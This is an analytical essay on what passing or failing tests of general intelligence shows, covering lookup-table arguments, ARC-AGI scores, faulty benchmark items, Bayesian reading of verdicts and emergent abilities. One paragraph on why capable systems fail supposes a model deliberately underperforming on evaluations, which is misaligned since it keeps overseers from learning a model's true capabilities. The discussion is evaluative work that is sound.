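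If Block's machine is conceivable, however impractical, then passing does not logically guarantee intelligence, and how a system produces its answers also matters.

In his 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?", Daniel Dennett argued that the only version of Turing's test worth discussing is the unrestricted one, in which the judge may ask anything they could ask a person. He compared it to a quick test of whether a city is great, which checks whether a visitor on a randomly chosen day can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A city that offers all of these almost certainly offers much more. The people of a small town could pass the test by hiring some musicians, some basketball players and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt, but they would have to know the list and have a reason to go to the trouble.

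Dennett's reply shows that a collection of tricks is very unlikely to survive a long conversation with a judge who asks unexpected questions. It doesn't refute Block, because his table also contains answers to unexpected questions. The reply also doesn't apply to most tests that people run. The interrogators who took GPT-4.5 for a person had five minutes and judged mostly by style and social behaviour. And when a test is public and a pass is good publicity, developers know the list and have good reason to hire the musicians.

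The forum post *General intelligence test* also questions whether conversation is as broad as it seems, because a program can now learn from millions of examples on the internet. It recommends giving the system an unannounced practical problem outside the area it was built for.

Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle but shows that the table would be impossibly large. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so a table covering conversations of *n* characters needs about 2ⁿ entries. Physicists estimate that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits, which Shieber raises to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. Since log₂ 10²⁰⁰ is about 670, a table as large as the universe could cover only about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people can say in less than a minute. His later calculation, summarised in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), reduces the limit to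 a few seconds. By the same arithmetic, a computer with ten terabytes of storage could cover about nine words.

A smaller table might still pass if it contained the conversations the judges chose, so Shieber assumes that they choose at random from all possible conversations. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in only half of these. By his formula, the chance that it succeeds in more than three-quarters of 1,000 test conversations is about 1 in 10²⁷. Real judges are much more predictable, since many begin by asking how the other person is. A machine could therefore store replies to the usual openings and do better than this calculation suggests, at least at the start of a conversation.

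Shieber shows that no physically possible machine could pass a reasonably long and varied test just by storing conversations. A machine that passed would need a more compact method of producing replies. He proposes that any machine with such a method is intelligent, but his calculation doesn't prove this. A language model is compact in his sense, because it can respond sensibly to sentences that nobody has written before. But it might still rely on patterns that work in conversation and fail elsewhere.

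### Skill bought with data or built-in knowledge

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can give a system skill at any task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying practically unlimited training data. He imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, with a good move for each. In a new situation, it uses the move stored for the most similar one. With enough data the program would play very well, but it would be no better at coping with anything really new.

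This program resembles Block's table, except that it stores only a sample of the situations and handles the others by their similarity to the stored ones. Shieber's argument therefore doesn't rule it out, and someone could build it.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it did not know beforehand. If we leave out the averages and weights, his formula for a single task is

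intelligence ≈ difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

The difficulty of generalising is roughly how far the new situations differ from those the system has already met. If two systems reach the same skill from the same experience, the one that started with less knowledge of the task is more intelligent.

Chollet's definition explains why chess skill is better evidence of general intelligence in a person than in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that are useful for many other things. A machine can play it without those abilities, as Deep Blue did.

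Skill gained from large amounts of training data is still skill, however. An employer who needs invoices processed doesn't care how much data the system required, and Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. A system with enough skill of this kind to do most jobs better than people would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, and its pass would be false only under a definition like Chollet's.

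Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI-1, to limit how much skill a system could get from built-in knowledge or training data. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. To limit the role of built-in knowledge, Chollet used puzzles that need no language or facts about the world, only notions that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. To limit the role of training data, he gave each puzzle its own rule, had people write the puzzles by hand and kept some of them secret.

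He acknowledged several weaknesses at the time. Nobody had shown that success on the puzzles predicts success at anything else, and with only 1,000 puzzles, some might overlap enough to allow a shortcut.

The limit on training data turned out to be the weaker of the two. Chollet had said that a benchmark should avoid tasks for which people can generate new data at will. By 2024 researchers had written programs that generated new data for ARC, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) lists them among the community's valuable tools.

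Roitblat suggests how a model could pass without reasoning. People could generate every grid pattern that fits the rules, label each one with the transformations it might illustrate, and have the model report the labels. Like Block's table, the full set would be too large to build. The median grid has 9 rows and 10 columns, which allows 10⁹⁰ colourings, and people could label only a negligible share of them. But they wouldn't have to cover them all. Training on a large sample of puzzles is practical, as the winners of the 2025 contest showed.

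### What the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scores showed

ARC-AGI-1 lasted fairly well. In 2024 a five-month contest with a $600,000 grand prize raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%. Nobody won the grand prize, which *ARC Prize 2024* took as strong evidence that no solution yet existed. Within weeks, OpenAI's o3 model scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing, although it was not eligible for the prize. By September 2026 the benchmark was nearly saturated, according to *PotARCin* (2026), and ARC Prize has confirmed a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

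ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in early 2025, has the same format but more complex rules. At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle without training. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report these results:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC, a network with 76,000 adjustable numbers that trains on one puzzle at a time | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million | 45% | 8% |
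| NVARC, the contest winner with the practice puzzles | Not given | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not given | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a harness that checks and revises its answers | Not given | 54% |

In February 2026 Google announced that a later version of its Gemini 3 Deep Think model had scored 84.6%. Scores on the second benchmark had therefore risen from very low to fairly high in about a year.

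The two smallest systems show that a program needs very little to solve some of the puzzles. CompressARC was trained only on the puzzle it was solving, so its skill did not come from other data. By Chollet's formula it learns quite efficiently, but only within one narrow kind of task. Nobody would take a score of one fifth to mean that its network of 76,000 parameters had a fifth of general intelligence.

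The large models are harder to judge. Chollet suggested in 2019 that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of everyday tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative. In 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that the models had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to reason about new problems. But they thought the models reasoned well only where their training data covered the subject and their answers could be checked, and that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way.

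Some of the relevant knowledge may be about ARC itself. A model receives the puzzles as grids of digits, each standing for a colour that people see. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched digits to the right colours, though the prompt had mentioned neither colours nor ARC. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. The colour matching doesn't show that it had memorised the hidden puzzles, and it's hard to say how much the familiarity helped.

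Performance also didn't carry over well to a new format. In March 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, scored 0.37% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Some of the gap may come from the newer benchmark's harness and harsh scoring formula, but a general ability to learn unfamiliar rules should have produced a higher score. High scores on ARC-AGI-1 were evidence that models could work out new rules in a familiar format, but not that they could learn any new task as people do.

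Dhar and colleagues found that language models with higher ARC scores did not always have higher ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. This is rather weak evidence against ARC, because people may vote for a friendly tone or a neat layout. They also found that ARC scores don't track performance on practical tasks, such as extracting names from a text. This finding is more relevant, and it suggests that a company should not choose a model for office work by its ARC score.

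### Whether critics move the goalposts

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as playing good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. People call this the AI effect, or moving the goalposts. The complaint is understandable, because chess, Winograd schemas and ARC-AGI-1 all seemed to require general intelligence until machines could do them, and then critics asked for something else.

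Chollet answers that the complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its product. A chess program is only the product of its engineers' intelligence, "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" of a written proof. He concludes that no single skill can demonstrate intelligence except the skill of learning across a broad range of tasks. Roitblat similarly thinks that people who seem to move the goalposts are recognising that a machine can solve a problem without general intelligence.

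The objection that a pass shows only narrow skill is a good one for Deep Blue, which could only play chess. It is less convincing when one model plays unfamiliar games, writes software and discusses law, because its engineers did not write a separate program for each. A critic could also use it to dismiss any success by saying each time that the range was not broad enough.

In 2012 Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist, asked the creators of the Winograd challenge whether a system's success would be enough to convince them that it was intelligent. Anyone who proposes a test can answer this question in advance, and doing so helps to separate fair criticism from evasion. A person who says yes and later changes their mind should identify the fault in the test and provide evidence of it. Davis and his colleagues did this by citing the 37 sentences that contained cues and the lower scores on altered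 versions. Chollet's position is easier to defend because he had said from the start that ARC's validity was unproven and that he planned to add puzzles. A critic who rejects every result without saying what would count is moving the goalposts, even if each objection sounds reasonable.

### Defences against a narrow pass

Hidden items are the usual defence against memorising. They also showed that the programs in the 2016 Winograd contest had knowledge only of published examples. But they do little against training aimed at the test. Such practice still helped NVARC, which scored its 24% on completely secret puzzles. Keeping items secret from commercial models is also difficult, because the examiner has to send each item to the company's computers. ARC Prize therefore has one set of puzzles for testing such models, with some risk of leaks, and a fully private set for contest entries. Secrecy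 also prevents outsiders from checking the items for mistakes or cues.

Examiners can look for cues by altering the items. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar and colleagues gave models fragments such as "because it is too large". Nobody can tell from this fragment what is too large, so a model that does better than chance must be using a cue. An examiner can also require correct answers to both sentences of a Winograd pair. A program that ignores the word that differs between them gets half the sentences right but none of the pairs. A program that gets 90% of the sentences right must have solved at least 80% of the pairs, so a high score is harder to attribute to such a shortcut than a middling one. Examiners should also give the altered test to people, to check whether the changes have simply made it harder.

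Tests of transfer come closer to what Chollet means by intelligence. He suggests training a system on one game and then measuring how much practice it needs to learn related games that the system's developers have not seen. A strong human player of *Dota 2*, a fantasy battle game, can play a new character well at the first attempt, so a system that had learned the game as people do should manage it too. *PotARCin* applies the same idea to ARC-AGI-1 by testing whether a model that has worked out a puzzle's rule can use it in closely related tasks. A model that relies on cues or a narrow program is unlikely to pass such a test. Its weakness is that someone has to decide how different the new task should be. If it is too similar, training on the old task will be enough, and if it is too different, a person might fail as well. It is also hard to be sure that any task is new to a model trained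 on much of the internet.

The remaining defence is to replace each test once systems can pass it. Replacement helps only if the new test corrects what was wrong with the old one. Researchers followed the Winograd challenge with WinoGrande, which has about 44,000 sentences written by paid internet workers, but Kocijan and colleagues say that many of the sentences are flawed. ARC-AGI-3 is a more useful replacement because its games require exploration, which the earlier ARC puzzles did not test. A replacement also has to last long enough to be useful. The Winograd challenge lasted about eight years, ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3's result, and ARC-AGI-2 lasted about one year.

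## What a pass and a fail each establish

A system can pass because of narrow skill, contamination or luck, so a pass is evidence of general intelligence but not proof of it. The strength of the evidence depends on how often generally intelligent systems pass and how often other systems do. Bayes' rule combines these two rates with the *prior*, the probability someone gave to the system being generally intelligent before the test, to give the probability after a pass.

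### Bayes' rule applied to a verdict

Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 systems like the candidate have the capability, so the prior is 10%. If capable systems pass 90% of the time, 90 of the 100 will pass. If incapable systems pass 5% of the time, 45 of the other 900 will pass. Of these 135 passes, 90 come from capable systems, so a pass raises the probability that the candidate has the capability from 10% to 67%. If incapable systems instead pass half the time, 450 of them will pass. Capable systems then account for only 90 of 540 passes, and a pass raises the probability to 17%.

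In symbols, with *C* for "the system has the capability" and a vertical bar for "given that", the rule is

P(*C* | pass) = P(pass | *C*) × P(*C*) ÷ [P(pass | *C*) × P(*C*) + P(pass | not *C*) × P(not *C*)].

The part before the division sign is the share of systems that are capable and pass, and the part in brackets is the share that pass, capable or not. The rule for a fail replaces "pass" with "fail". In the first example, 10 capable and 855 incapable systems fail, so a fail lowers the probability that a system is capable from 10% to 10/865, or about 1%.

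| Capable systems pass | Incapable systems pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 67% | 1% |
| 90% | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 40% | 5% | 47% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 53% | Nearly 10% |

In the bottom two rows, capable systems often fail. A pass is still fairly strong evidence, but a fail hardly changes the original 10%. The last row describes a very hard test, which almost every system fails whether or not it has the capability.

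The calculation is quicker with odds. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. In the first row, a capable system is 18 times as likely to pass as an incapable one (90% ÷ 5%). Multiplying the odds by this *likelihood ratio* gives 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. The same pass would raise a prior of 1% to only 15%, and a prior of 50% to 95%. Two people can therefore agree on the definition and the quality of the test and still disagree about whether a system that passed is capable.

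A pass on a second test of the same quality would multiply the odds by 18 again, raising them to 36 to 1, a probability of 97%. This holds only if an incapable system that passed the first test is no more likely than other incapable systems to pass the second. If both tests were in the system's training data, the second pass adds very little evidence.

The rule also implies that if a pass would raise the probability, a fail must lower it at least slightly. So Mappouras cannot be quite right to treat a pass as conclusive and a fail as no evidence. A fail on one of his tests should count against a system, though the effect may be too small to notice.

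### Why nobody knows the rates

Doctors can look up the error rates of a medical test because researchers have tried it on patients whose condition they knew from a more reliable method, such as a biopsy. Measuring the error rates of a general intelligence test in the same way would require a large group of machines known to have general intelligence and another group known to lack it. No machines are known to have it. People could be tested in their place, but they may pass at a very different rate than generally intelligent machines would.

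The second group, systems without general intelligence, is easier to assemble because everyone agrees that ELIZA and Deep Blue belong in it. But they are poor substitutes for a modern language model whose general intelligence is in doubt. The rate of false passes also changes as developers learn about a test, which happened with the Winograd schemas.

The prior is no easier to find. It could come from a survey of forecasters, but their answers vary by decades depending on how the question is worded.

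The rule is still useful for checking a claim. To go from 10% to 90% confidence, someone needs a likelihood ratio of 81. If capable systems pass 90% of the time, incapable ones must pass only about 1% of the time. Anyone who had serious doubts and says a single pass convinced them is in effect claiming that incapable systems pass no more often than that. This is hard to believe of a public test, given what happened with chess and the Winograd schemas.

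### Moor's reading of the Turing test

People often read Turing's test as an *operational definition*, in which being intelligent means passing. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block objects that this makes the test infallible by definition. It would be absurd to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for a reason other than lack of intelligence. Bayes' rule would have no use, because there would be no false passes or false fails.

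James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed a different reading in *An analysis of the turing test* (1976). In the central argument, quoted in Proudfoot's *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (2020), Moor held that we believe other people think because thinking is part of our best theory of why they act as they do, and that this theory involves certain processes inside them. He argued that we could come to know in the same way that a computer thinks. Moor later wrote that a machine's success in a rigorous test would give us "good inductive grounds" for calling it intelligent. His *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001) defends the test as inductive and rejects the operational definition.

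Moor treats a pass as inductive evidence of intelligence, which later findings can overturn. In his example, a machine passes and then turns out to have been under a human's remote control. We would then change our minds about the machine's intelligence, even though it would have met an operational definition by passing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy largely agrees with Moor but says he treats the test too much as a single event. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that an unintelligent machine might get through one game by luck. The encyclopedia replies that enough long games against different expert players can make this as unlikely as anyone wants. Turing never said how much confidence a given level of success should give us. Playing more games makes a lucky pass less likely, but it does much less to rule out a machine that passes through a narrow skill that works in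 every game.

Proudfoot rejects Moor's account of what Turing meant. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, she points out that in 1948 Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", whose use depends partly on the observer's state of mind and training. In her view, Turing thought of intelligence somewhat as many philosophers think of colour. A thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light, and a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. If so, there is no separate fact inside the machine that a pass could be evidence of.

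She may well be right about Turing, but most people who argue about AGI today want to know what a system can do, and that doesn't depend on how an interrogator feels about it. For them, a test result can only be evidence, as Moor said.

### Why capable systems fail

Weak elicitation is a common reason for a false fail. Roitblat describes a study of medical diagnosis in which a language model working alone appeared to do better than doctors using the same model. The researchers had spent a long time refining the model's prompt, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the study really compared two sets of prompts. A tester who saw only the doctors' results might have decided that the model was bad at diagnosis.

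The gap was larger on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model scored 32% with a programming tool, but Epoch measured 11%. According to a comment on the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch did not know what produced the higher figures and was fairly sure that no public user could reproduce them. In November 2025, Epoch raised the limit on how much text a model could read and write per problem tenfold, because more and more models were reaching it.

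Some failures have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 problems when Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on the hardest tier in July 2025. Epoch generally marked these attempts as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved the eight affected problems, it would have scored 19%.

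A system may also underperform deliberately. Developers might want a model to look weak if a strong result would bring stricter rules, or a model might have learned in training that low scores lead to outcomes it favours. This is a reason to trust fails less than passes, just as a good violinist can easily play badly but someone who has never held a violin cannot fake a good performance. People also fail on purpose. Jones and Bergen found that some of their human witnesses pretended to be machines.

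Other failures come from tasks that are unfair to a particular kind of system. Robert French argued in 1990 that an interrogator could expose any machine by asking it to rate invented words, such as "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal or "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear. People's answers depend on countless associations they pick up from their culture, and a machine could reason very well without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether people agree on the answers. Today's language models probably share many of these associations because they learn from what people write, so French's objection would apply better to a machine that learned in some other way. An intelligent being might also fail Turing's test because it refused to pretend to be something else.

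Testers can make a fail more convincing by trying several prompts and harnesses, letting the developer try, rerunning interrupted attempts, and checking whether the system fails easier versions of the task. They also have to check the test itself for faults.

### Faulty items in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from real faults that people reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and must write its own fix that passes automatic tests it cannot see. OpenAI put the collection together in 2024 from 1,699 problems, each checked by three experts.

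By February 2026 the best score was 80.9% and progress had slowed. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, so it audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these problems had serious faults:

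- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem never mentioned, so a working fix with a different name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. One problem described a single mathematical fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

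OpenAI chose 138 problems that were hard for o3, so the fault rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower than the 59.4% in this sample. But the sample's 82 faulty problems alone make up about 16% of the full 500. A programmer who solved every fair problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and would fail if the pass mark were 85%.

The faulty problems can cause a false fail for one system and a false pass for another that has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it had memorized roughly which version of the software introduced this setting. Success on such a problem is better evidence of contamination than of programming skill.

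OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. A later OpenAI audit found serious faults in SWE-bench Pro too, affecting about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

FrontierMath had even more errors, although expert mathematicians had written and checked the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. In an earlier correction, Epoch had found that several models correctly answered a problem as written, but the answer key was for the problem its author had intended.

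Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the June correction, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consulting company Digital Applied, gives GPT-5.5 about 35% on the hardest tier before the correction and 72.5% after it. The corrections alone could raise a score by about that much at most, so the two runs may have differed in other ways.

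Such errors barely affect a comparison between models if they lower every model's score by a similar amount. They matter much more for a pass-or-fail verdict, because the pass mark is fixed. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-5.5 would have failed the old version and passed the new one.

### How many people would pass

Most people would fail many of the proposed tests of general intelligence. They would score lower on the SAT than Metaculus requires, and most adults do not have the university degree that the robot college student test requires. Probably nobody could do eight of the ten tasks on the Marcus–Brundage list. Most people would pass the coffee test, however.

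People do badly on hard benchmarks too. Digital Applied reports that about 40 outstanding undergraduates and experts took part in a FrontierMath competition at MIT. The average score was 19% on 23 problems from the easier tiers. Together, the participants solved 35%. Some of those problems may have been faulty, so the true figures could be a bit higher. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version of these tiers.

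If people have general intelligence and most of them would fail a test, general intelligence is not enough to pass it. A machine's failure is then weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence, as in the last row of the table above, so anyone who uses such a test to show that a system is not AGI needs a further argument.

One could argue that AGI should match humanity as a whole rather than any one person. This definition is coherent, and under it a person's failure has no bearing on whether the test is fair. But no individual would then count as having general intelligence, so supporters of the definition could not also cite individuals as examples of it.

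Machines' abilities are so uneven that a machine can succeed at the hardest tasks and still fail easy ones. Easy tasks are therefore still necessary, and a test that most people pass is often better than a hard one at revealing what a machine lacks.

### From one performance to general intelligence

People use a single pass to support claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Extra evidence it needs |
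|---|---|
| The system produced this performance | A full record of the run, a check of the scoring and the items, and proof that nobody helped |
| It will do as well on similar tasks | New items of the same kind, repeated runs, and a count of the failures as well as the successes |
| It will do well on other kinds of task | Results on those tasks, or proof that scores on this test predict them for systems of this sort |
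| It has general intelligence | A stated definition, results across everything the definition covers, and evidence against narrower explanations |

A good record can settle the first claim while leaving the second open. AI systems have solved some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a proof-checking program can confirm that a proof is correct. But Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* points out that nobody knows how many people have tried to solve these problems with AI, which problems and models they chose, or how much computing they used. One proof in three attempts and one in three thousand would look the same in a press release but justify very different expectations about the next problem.

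Success on one kind of task can be a poor guide to success on another, even when the two seem closely related. When OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath, the benchmark's main developer, Elliot Glazer, expected the model to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini, with a similar score, was nowhere near that standard, though later models did reach it.

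The philosopher Keith Gunderson made a similar complaint about Turing's test in 1964, comparing Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when it only sucks up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a good interrogator can use conversation to test memory, arithmetic, knowledge of politics and much else. Like Dennett's defence of the unrestricted test, this reply works best for long conversations. McPherson recommends testing systems on many tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen, because researchers can then check statistically whether the scores predict performance on later tests.

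The last step is the hardest because a narrower explanation may fit all the results so far. Roitblat compares overlooking this possibility to seeing an empty cookie jar and claiming to know who took the cookies. The jar alone doesn't prove who did it, but it is good evidence against a child who was the only person at home. Similarly, a pass supports general intelligence to the extent that testers have ruled out other explanations. Roitblat wants experiments designed to rule them out, like those psychologists used in the 1980s to find out whether animals had learned concepts or only particular associations.

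Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support the first two claims well, because ARC Prize published replays and Astra scored highly on non-public games in every run with the Provider Adapter. The evidence for the third claim is mixed, because Astra did much worse on business tasks. ARC Prize did not make the fourth claim.

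## Verdicts compared with graded results

A verdict records only which side of the pass mark a score falls on. If the mark is 80, systems that score 81 and 99 get the same verdict, while systems that score 79 and 81 get opposite ones, though luck alone could explain the difference between their scores. A system that improves from 20 to 79 over two years fails every time, so anyone who sees only the verdicts will think nothing has changed. A graded result, such as a score, a level or a profile of scores, keeps at least some of these differences.

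The lost detail affects how much a result should change one's mind. Suppose capable systems score 85 on average and incapable ones 75, both on bell curves with a standard deviation of 5, and the prior is 10%. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

| What the reader learns | Probability that the system is capable |
|---|---|
| It passed | 37% |
| It scored 81 | 14% |
| It scored 99 | Over 99% |
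| It failed | 2% |
| It scored 79 | 7% |

A reader who is told only that a system passed will be much too confident if it scored 81 and not confident enough if it scored 99. Nobody knows the real curves, and a score of 99 could also indicate contamination, so the last decimal places mean little. But the reader needs to see the score to suspect contamination from it.

### The cost of splitting a scale in two

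Psychologists often split people into two groups before analysing a measurement, for instance into "anxious" and "not anxious" at the median score. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) argue in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* that this is rarely defensible. They generated two measurements for each of 50 imaginary people, and the correlation between them was 0.30, which was statistically significant. Splitting one measurement at the median reduced the correlation to 0.21, which was no longer significant. Splitting both reduced it to 0.06.

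The sample was small, but the loss is predictable. If both measurements follow bell curves, splitting one of them at its average multiplies the true correlation by 0.798. A correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.32, and the chance that a study of 50 people detects it drops from 84% to 63%, about the same drop as discarding the data on 18 of them would cause.

The further a pass mark is from the average, the more it weakens the correlation between test results and other measures. A pass mark one standard deviation from the average multiplies the correlation by 0.662. By the same formula, a mark that only the top 5% reach multiplies it by about 0.47. Tests of general intelligence often have marks this hard to reach, so their verdicts are particularly poor at showing how systems differ or what else those differences predict.

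In a simulation of 10,000 people, MacCallum and colleagues found that splitting reduced a measurement's reliability from 0.80 (where 1 is perfect) to about 0.50 to 0.60, depending on how they defined a person's true score. They were testing the argument, which some researchers use to defend splitting, that a rough measurement can at least separate high from low. They also looked through 958 articles in three psychology journals and found that 110 had split at least one measurement, but only 22 of those gave a reason.

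MacCallum and colleagues accept splitting a scale into two groups in only two cases, both rare. One is a count with many people at one extreme, such as cigarettes smoked per day, where zero separates non-smokers from smokers. The other is a scale on which a proper statistical analysis has found two distinct groups and a clear boundary between them. Streiner (2002), in *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, is also critical of splitting but would allow it when the relation between two variables is not a straight line. MacCallum and colleagues disagree, because a split hides the shape of the curve. They seem to be right, since if people did best in exams when moderately anxious, a comparison of "anxious" and "not anxious" candidates might show no difference.

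The exception for distinct groups would justify a verdict of general intelligence if AI systems fell into two clusters with a wide gap between them. There is little sign of this so far. On Krakauer's scale for the common factor, GPT-3.5-Turbo scores 14 out of 100, GPT-4 scores 58 and GPT-4o scores 86. That looks more like a continuum than two groups, although the scale covers only 19 models, which is too few to be sure.

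These studies are about research, which aims to find out how things are related, so they don't show that a licensing authority is wrong to refuse a licence to someone who scored 79. But they do suggest that the authority should record the 79 and divide scores into passes and fails only when it makes the decision.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

All-or-nothing scoring can also distort how a capability appears to have developed over time. The table below applies the "all" rule to a single task with ten independent steps.

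| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in ten steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A developer who raises the accuracy per step from 0.50 to 0.80 removes an average of three mistakes per task but adds only 11 points to the success rate. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes less than one mistake per task and adds 55 points. A pass mark of 80% exaggerates this contrast, since only the system in the last row passes. Small tests make early progress even harder to see, because the system in the first row would score zero on 100 such tasks about nine times out of ten.

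In 2022 many researchers thought that language models really improved in jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it from the smaller models' results. On some tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. This was worrying because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

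Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. In their simple model, the chance of getting one token right is *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), where *c* is positive and α is negative, so it rises smoothly with the number of adjustable parameters *N*. If an answer counts only when all *L* of its tokens are right, the chance of success is about *p*^*L*, which for long answers stays close to zero and then climbs steeply as *N* grows. If the scorer counts wrong tokens instead, the expected number is about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls smoothly.

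They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family with problems such as adding two four-digit numbers. As the models got larger, scores for the same answers jumped when only exact answers counted, but improved gradually when scoring counted the edits needed to correct each answer. With more test problems, they found that even the smallest models gave exact answers more often than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the abilities that people had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model rates the right option as the most likely.

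Researchers have also produced a sudden jump in apparent ability on purpose, by changing how they scored the results. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to gain a new ability suddenly.

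Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that models never have them. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. The most direct reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models and compared them by *pre-training loss* (how badly a model predicts its training text) instead of by size. On eight of 12 sets of tasks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and school mathematics in English and Chinese, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

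Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions by the probability that a model gave to the right option, which can change by any amount. The threshold remained, which is good evidence that the scoring rule does not fully explain it. However, scores rose gradually once models were past the threshold, so the graph bends there instead of jumping. A pass mark of, say, 60% would still make that gradual rise look sudden.

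Papers still disagree about how far scoring explains apparent jumps in performance. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in several continuous measures at once, including the length of the words a model uses. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) attributes apparent jumps largely to scoring, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains only some of them. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, think both sides have paid too much attention to benchmark curves. They want evidence of a new mechanism inside the model, and say that most of the 137 abilities on a list from 2022 have not yet been tested for this.

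*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that researchers try a continuous score, look at easy and hard items separately, and vary the prompts before announcing a jump in ability. This advice is useful for pass-or-fail tests because the underlying scores will often show whether a system that failed in March and passed in June improved abruptly or had been getting closer for years.

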